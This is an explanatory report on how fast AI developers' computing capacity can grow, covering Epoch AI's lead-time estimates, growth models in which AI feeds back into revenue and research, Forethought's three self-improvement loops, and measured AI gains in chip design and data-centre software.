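Epoch AI argued in 2025 that AI developers would soon have to expand more slowly, because larger investments take longer to finish. A developer can rent $30 million of chips almost at once and buy several hundred million dollars' worth in about half a year. A site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two or three years to build, and investments of around $300 billion require new chip factories, which take four or five. Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year of lead time.

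At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing capacity, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The "trillion-dollar cluster" in this argument is all of a developer's capacity combined. If it were all on one site, that site would need about 26 gigawatts, half of Great Britain's peak demand.

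The size of the delay is surprising at first. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so if each step simply arrived a year later than planned, the delay would be under two years. To get a delay of five years, growth itself has to slow down. This happens if a developer waits to see what each expansion earns before it orders the next one. Suppose that every round of expansion multiplies capacity by 2.2, and that the first round takes a year. If lead times grow with scale, later rounds take longer, and the yearly growth rate falls:

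growth rate = ln(2.2) ÷ (1 + a·log₁₀(K/15))

Here K is capacity in billions of dollars and a is the number of years that each tenfold increase adds. This simple model reproduces Epoch AI's date and shows how much that date depends on a.

| Lead time added by each tenfold increase | Capacity reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | Early 2034 |
| 1 year | Late 2035 |

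Epoch AI's best guess is a year, but in one of its caveats it uses eight months as the central figure and considers four months plausible. The dates in the table also depend on the starting point. If the first round takes two years instead of one, and growth still begins at 2.2-fold a year, the last date becomes 2033.

Events since then support the claim that large projects take longer. Fitzgerald reports that Meta's leases on its Louisiana site begin in 2029, which fits the date Epoch AI gave. The long waits for lithography machines and power lines also support the claim.

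The claim that investors would wait for results has proved much less accurate. Epoch AI pointed to the disbelief that met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. By late 2026, one economist was projecting $10.3 trillion for the whole expansion, and Anthropic and OpenAI had signed commitments worth roughly $1.6 trillion, much of it for capacity not yet built. A long lead time delays the first delivery, but it doesn't slow growth if buyers place their next orders before that delivery arrives. Growth slows only if they order too little or the projects slip.

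Deliveries have not slowed so far, either. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from about 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9. Its commitments average about $176 billion a year to the end of 2030. That would pay for 11 gigawatts at a rent of $3 per processor-hour, or 21 gigawatts at Epoch AI's full yearly cost. At $38 billion per gigawatt, this capacity would be worth $420 billion to $790 billion on average over the period, and presumably more by the end.

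A trillion dollars of capacity at one developer therefore looks possible in the early 2030s, even if some projects open a year or two late. If buyers stopped ordering capacity in advance, 2035 would be a better guess. OpenAI might have to stop, because its sales fall far short of the payments it has already promised.

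## Could AI loosen these limits itself?

AI systems already help to design the chips they run on. If they also raised the revenue from each chip, or shortened the wait for factories and power, existing capacity would make it easier to add more. By late 2026 companies had measured such effects in software and chip design. For factory yields, permits and construction, most of the numbers below only illustrate what AI might do.

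### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI could write better software for training and running models, design better chips, or use robots to build and run chip factories. Each is a feedback loop, because the resulting AI would be better or more plentiful and could do more of the same work.

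| Loop | Main delay | What someone has to pay for | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Researchers and computing time | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | Design work, then chips from existing factories | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | Factories, machines, robots and power | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

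Forethought calls its probabilities and its estimates of room for improvement very rough. Its chip-design loop also includes research on manufacturing at firms like TSMC and ASML.

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so acceleration is about as likely as not. In hardware, each past doubling of research produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, but some of that research money bought equipment that additional AI researchers can't replace. Production has the best odds of accelerating because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories. These odds are only about the amount of computing, and twice as many chips won't necessarily bring in twice as much revenue.

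The production loop needs by far the most money. Doubling the roughly $1 trillion of AI capacity in service would cost another $1 trillion at market prices, and it would take years because of the waits for chip factories and power lines. A software improvement can run on every chip already in service at almost no extra cost, so doubling the work those chips do would take only research. For comparison, Anthropic's development compute cost about $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Automating production requires robots that can do everything from mining to running a clean room, which is why Forethought expects the production loop to start last.

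### When growth speeds itself up

In the growth model, revenue is R = A·K^β, where K is capacity and A is demand at a given capacity. Until now A has grown at a rate of its own. But developers use part of their capacity to train better models, which customers will pay more for, so A may rise with capacity too. A simple way to write this is A = c·K^φ, where φ (phi) is the percentage by which A rises when capacity rises by 1%. Revenue is then

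**R = c·K^(β + φ)**

β measures how well revenue holds up when owners sell more of the same computing, and φ measures how much extra capacity improves the product. If they add up to more than 1, doubling capacity more than doubles revenue. Each dollar of capacity then earns more than before, and the next doubling takes less time. If they add up to less than 1, each dollar earns less and growth slows.

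The table shows one example on each side of the threshold. In both, β is 0.5 and the cash yield starts at 0.6. The owner reinvests everything, loses 20% of capacity a year and has no delivery lag.

| Capacity compared with the start | Yearly growth if φ = 0.3 (total 0.8) | Yearly growth if φ = 0.7 (total 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 49% | 49% |
| Double | 38% | 63% |
| 4 times | 29% | 81% |
| 8 times | 22% | 103% |
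| **Years to reach 8 times** | 7.5 | 3.9 |

If the total is 0.8, capacity stops growing at 243 times its starting size. If the total is 1.2, capacity would become infinite after about ten years, which is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

AI can raise growth substantially without crossing the threshold. Suppose c also grows at a rate of 0.2 a year because human researchers keep improving the models. With β at 0.5 and φ at zero, long-run growth is 49% a year, as before. With φ at 0.3, it is 172% a year, although β and φ still add up to only 0.8.

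A delivery lag slows growth in both cases. With a lag of one year, the faster owner in the table would be growing about 50% a year, rather than 103%, at eight times its starting size. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero.

Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI systems that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than six months, speed rises only 16-fold in the first four years and then quadruples every year. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. A developer can improve the software around a model in seconds, but designing a successor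 to EUV lithography could take decades.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's accounts which side of the threshold AI is on. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose twelvefold while its compute spending rose less than fivefold, which implies a total above 1.5. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose 47% and compute spending 77%, which implies about 0.7. Neither figure is a good estimate, because some of the revenue came from rivals' customers and some would have come anyway as businesses learned to use AI. Anthropic also paid more for each unit of compute in the third quarter.

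### The 2026 model of recursive self-improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the contributions that β + φ lumps together. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues derive this condition for progress in AI to accelerate without outside help, written here in simpler symbols:

**r·a/(1 − p) + v·(t + d) + v·a·(e + k)/(1 − p) > 1**

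| Symbol | Percentage rise in | When this rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| a | AI capability | Efficiency of algorithms |
| t, d | AI capability | Training compute (t), data (d) |
| v | Revenue | AI capability |
| r | Pace of algorithmic progress | AI capability |
| e, k | Pace of algorithmic progress | Compute for experiments (e), compute for running AI researchers (k) |
| p | Pace of algorithmic progress | Efficiency already achieved |

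The term r·a/(1 − p) represents the loop in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI, with no new chips. The term v·(t + d) represents the loop in which better AI earns money that buys training compute and data. The last term covers money spent on research compute, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. The product v·t plays much the same role as β + φ, since it measures how much revenue rises with 1% more training compute.

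The condition assumes that past discoveries don't make research accelerate by themselves (p is below 1), and that the loop through training compute and data is also too weak to do so alone. It also assumes that a 1% rise in revenue pays for 1% more of each kind of compute and data, with no delivery lag. That is reasonable for one small developer, whose purchases hardly affect the price of chips. But when the whole industry spends more in a year when factories are already full, much of the money goes into higher prices.

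Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the algorithm loop. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to accelerate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting little clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

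At 9%, the algorithm loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the two economic terms would have to supply the other 0.4. On the scale used by Cunningham and colleagues, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. By a rough calculation, buying training compute would supply all of that 0.4 if each point raised revenue by a little over 6%. That means a 16-point gain would have to nearly triple revenue.

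Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a single year, which suggests that the condition may be easy to meet. It doesn't show that the condition has been met, because the test counts only revenue that better models caused. That excludes, for instance, sales to people who had just discovered an existing product and, for the industry as a whole, sales that Anthropic took from OpenAI. Even so, the calculation shows that the economic loops could matter as much as AI's help with research.

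### How AI could act on each limit

| What AI could improve | Effect in the growth model | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per chip | Raises A and the cash yield | Some measurements |
| Chip designs | Raises computing power per dollar, but also δ | Company measurements |
| Factory yields | Lowers the cost of each chip | Conjecture |
| Permits and construction | Shortens the delivery lag, L | Conjecture |
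| Robots for scarce labour | Shortens L and lowers building costs | Conjecture |

Revenue per chip rises when software gets more useful work out of the same hardware. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If β is 0.5, a 0.7% gain in usable capacity raises revenue by only 0.35%, so AI would have to find many such improvements to change the industry's finances.

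AI may be starting to loosen these limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a 2026 survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. They also cite an eightfold rise between 2024 and mid-2026 in the lines of code added per engineer per day at Anthropic. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and more code doesn't always mean better models.

The measured gains are larger in chip design. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its own AI chip, and the designs of several simpler processors. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed Jalapeño in about half the usual time. AMD used OpenAI's models on its next flagship accelerator and improved the design by 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU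 design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) says AMD reportedly completed a year's worth of development in less than five months. Nvidia also uses AI agents in its chip engineering (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*).

Computing per watt in leading chips rises by about 40% a year. If all of AMD's 14% gain came as computing per watt, it would equal about five months of normal progress. It would be worth much more if AI could repeat it in every generation, on top of what engineers achieve anyway. The gain may shrink in use, because a better processor still has to wait for data from memory. Faster design brings better chips to the same factories sooner, but it doesn't produce more wafers. It also lowers the rent that owners can charge for older chips.

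AI has sped up one step between design and manufacturing. Nvidia reported in 2024 that generative AI had doubled the speed of its software for calculating masks, the templates for a chip's circuits. This gets a new chip into the factory earlier, but the lithography machines still expose the same number of wafers an hour.

AI might also raise factory yields by spotting the causes of defects. But yield can't exceed 100%, so at a factory where 70% of chips work, AI could increase the number of working chips by at most 43%, and only once for each manufacturing process. Many improvements to existing equipment have a similar limit, so they can speed up growth for a year or two but can't sustain it.

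Shorter delays would have a more lasting effect. At a rent of $6 per processor-hour, cutting the delivery lag from two years to one raises self-financed growth from 31% to 44% a year. AI could help shorten them by checking grid connections or drafting permit applications. In April 2025, Google and PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced a project to use AI on connection requests. But an application that takes a day to write instead of a month still has to go through the same public hearings. Opposition may also grow as builders propose more sites. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in early 2026 after local protests.

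Robots could also ease the shortage of electricians. If robots did half of an electrician's work, the same number of electricians could wire twice as many data centres. If robots did 90% of it, those electricians could wire ten times as many. The gain therefore depends mostly on how much of the work still needs people. Where a site is waiting for a power line, robots would also have to speed up work on the line.

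### Why better software can increase demand for chips

Suppose a law firm has AI review 100 contracts a month at $2 each. New software then halves the computing needed per review, and competition halves the price to $1. If the firm now has 140 contracts reviewed a month, it uses 30% less computing than before and pays $140 instead of $200. If it decides to check every old contract too and orders 400 reviews, it uses twice as much computing as before and pays $400. The same software can therefore lower or raise both computing use and spending, depending on how much more work the firm wants done at the lower price.

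Better software also makes AI good enough for jobs that customers wouldn't previously have given it at any price. Those jobs often need much more computing than a short chat answer, because an AI agent may work for hours and test its own results. Better coding models had this effect at OpenAI, where, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

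Processor rents rose while token prices fell, which suggests that new demand for chips was growing faster than efficiency gains could offset, at least until rents dipped in November 2026. If those gains had mainly let customers manage with fewer chips, rents would probably have fallen sooner.

### Would cash stop mattering?

Some researchers expect software to improve so quickly that today's revenue estimates will soon look far too low. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems that can fully automate AI research could lead to far more advanced systems within months, without any new chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research,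 with just 5% automation elsewhere, produces infinite growth within six years.

A less extreme case is enough to change the industry's finances. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. AI sales would have to rise about 7.4-fold, to $1.6 trillion a year, to pay for capex of $800 billion. If the thousandfold gain applied to serving customers as well as to training, the same chips would bring in 32 times as much revenue with β at 0.5, which is far more than enough. With β at 0.2, they would bring in four times as much, which is too little. Sales would just cover the capex with β at about 0.29. Whether software could raise revenue enough therefore depends heavily on how fast prices fall as AI becomes abundant, and nobody has measured β over anything close to a thousandfold increase.

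Other researchers doubt that software can improve so fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that some experiments have to be run one after another. If each experiment takes a week and its result determines the next one, a laboratory can run only 52 in a year, however many AI researchers it has. A shortage of chips could also slow software progress, because experiments need them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs.

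Customers may also adopt AI more slowly than the technology improves. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, also cited in the paper, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey is good evidence that most firms had been slow to benefit, but weaker evidence about future sales, because most of those three years came before the best coding agents and Anthropic's existing customers have greatly increased their spending.

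Even if AI revenue grows as fast as optimists expect, capacity could still grow slowly, because money does little to speed up the supply of lithography machines and power lines. If AI sales rose sevenfold in a year, developers could not buy seven times as many chips. They would bid up rents and chip prices, and much of the money would go to the owners of racks and factories. Those owners would have a strong incentive to expand, but new factories would still take years to open unless AI could also build them faster.
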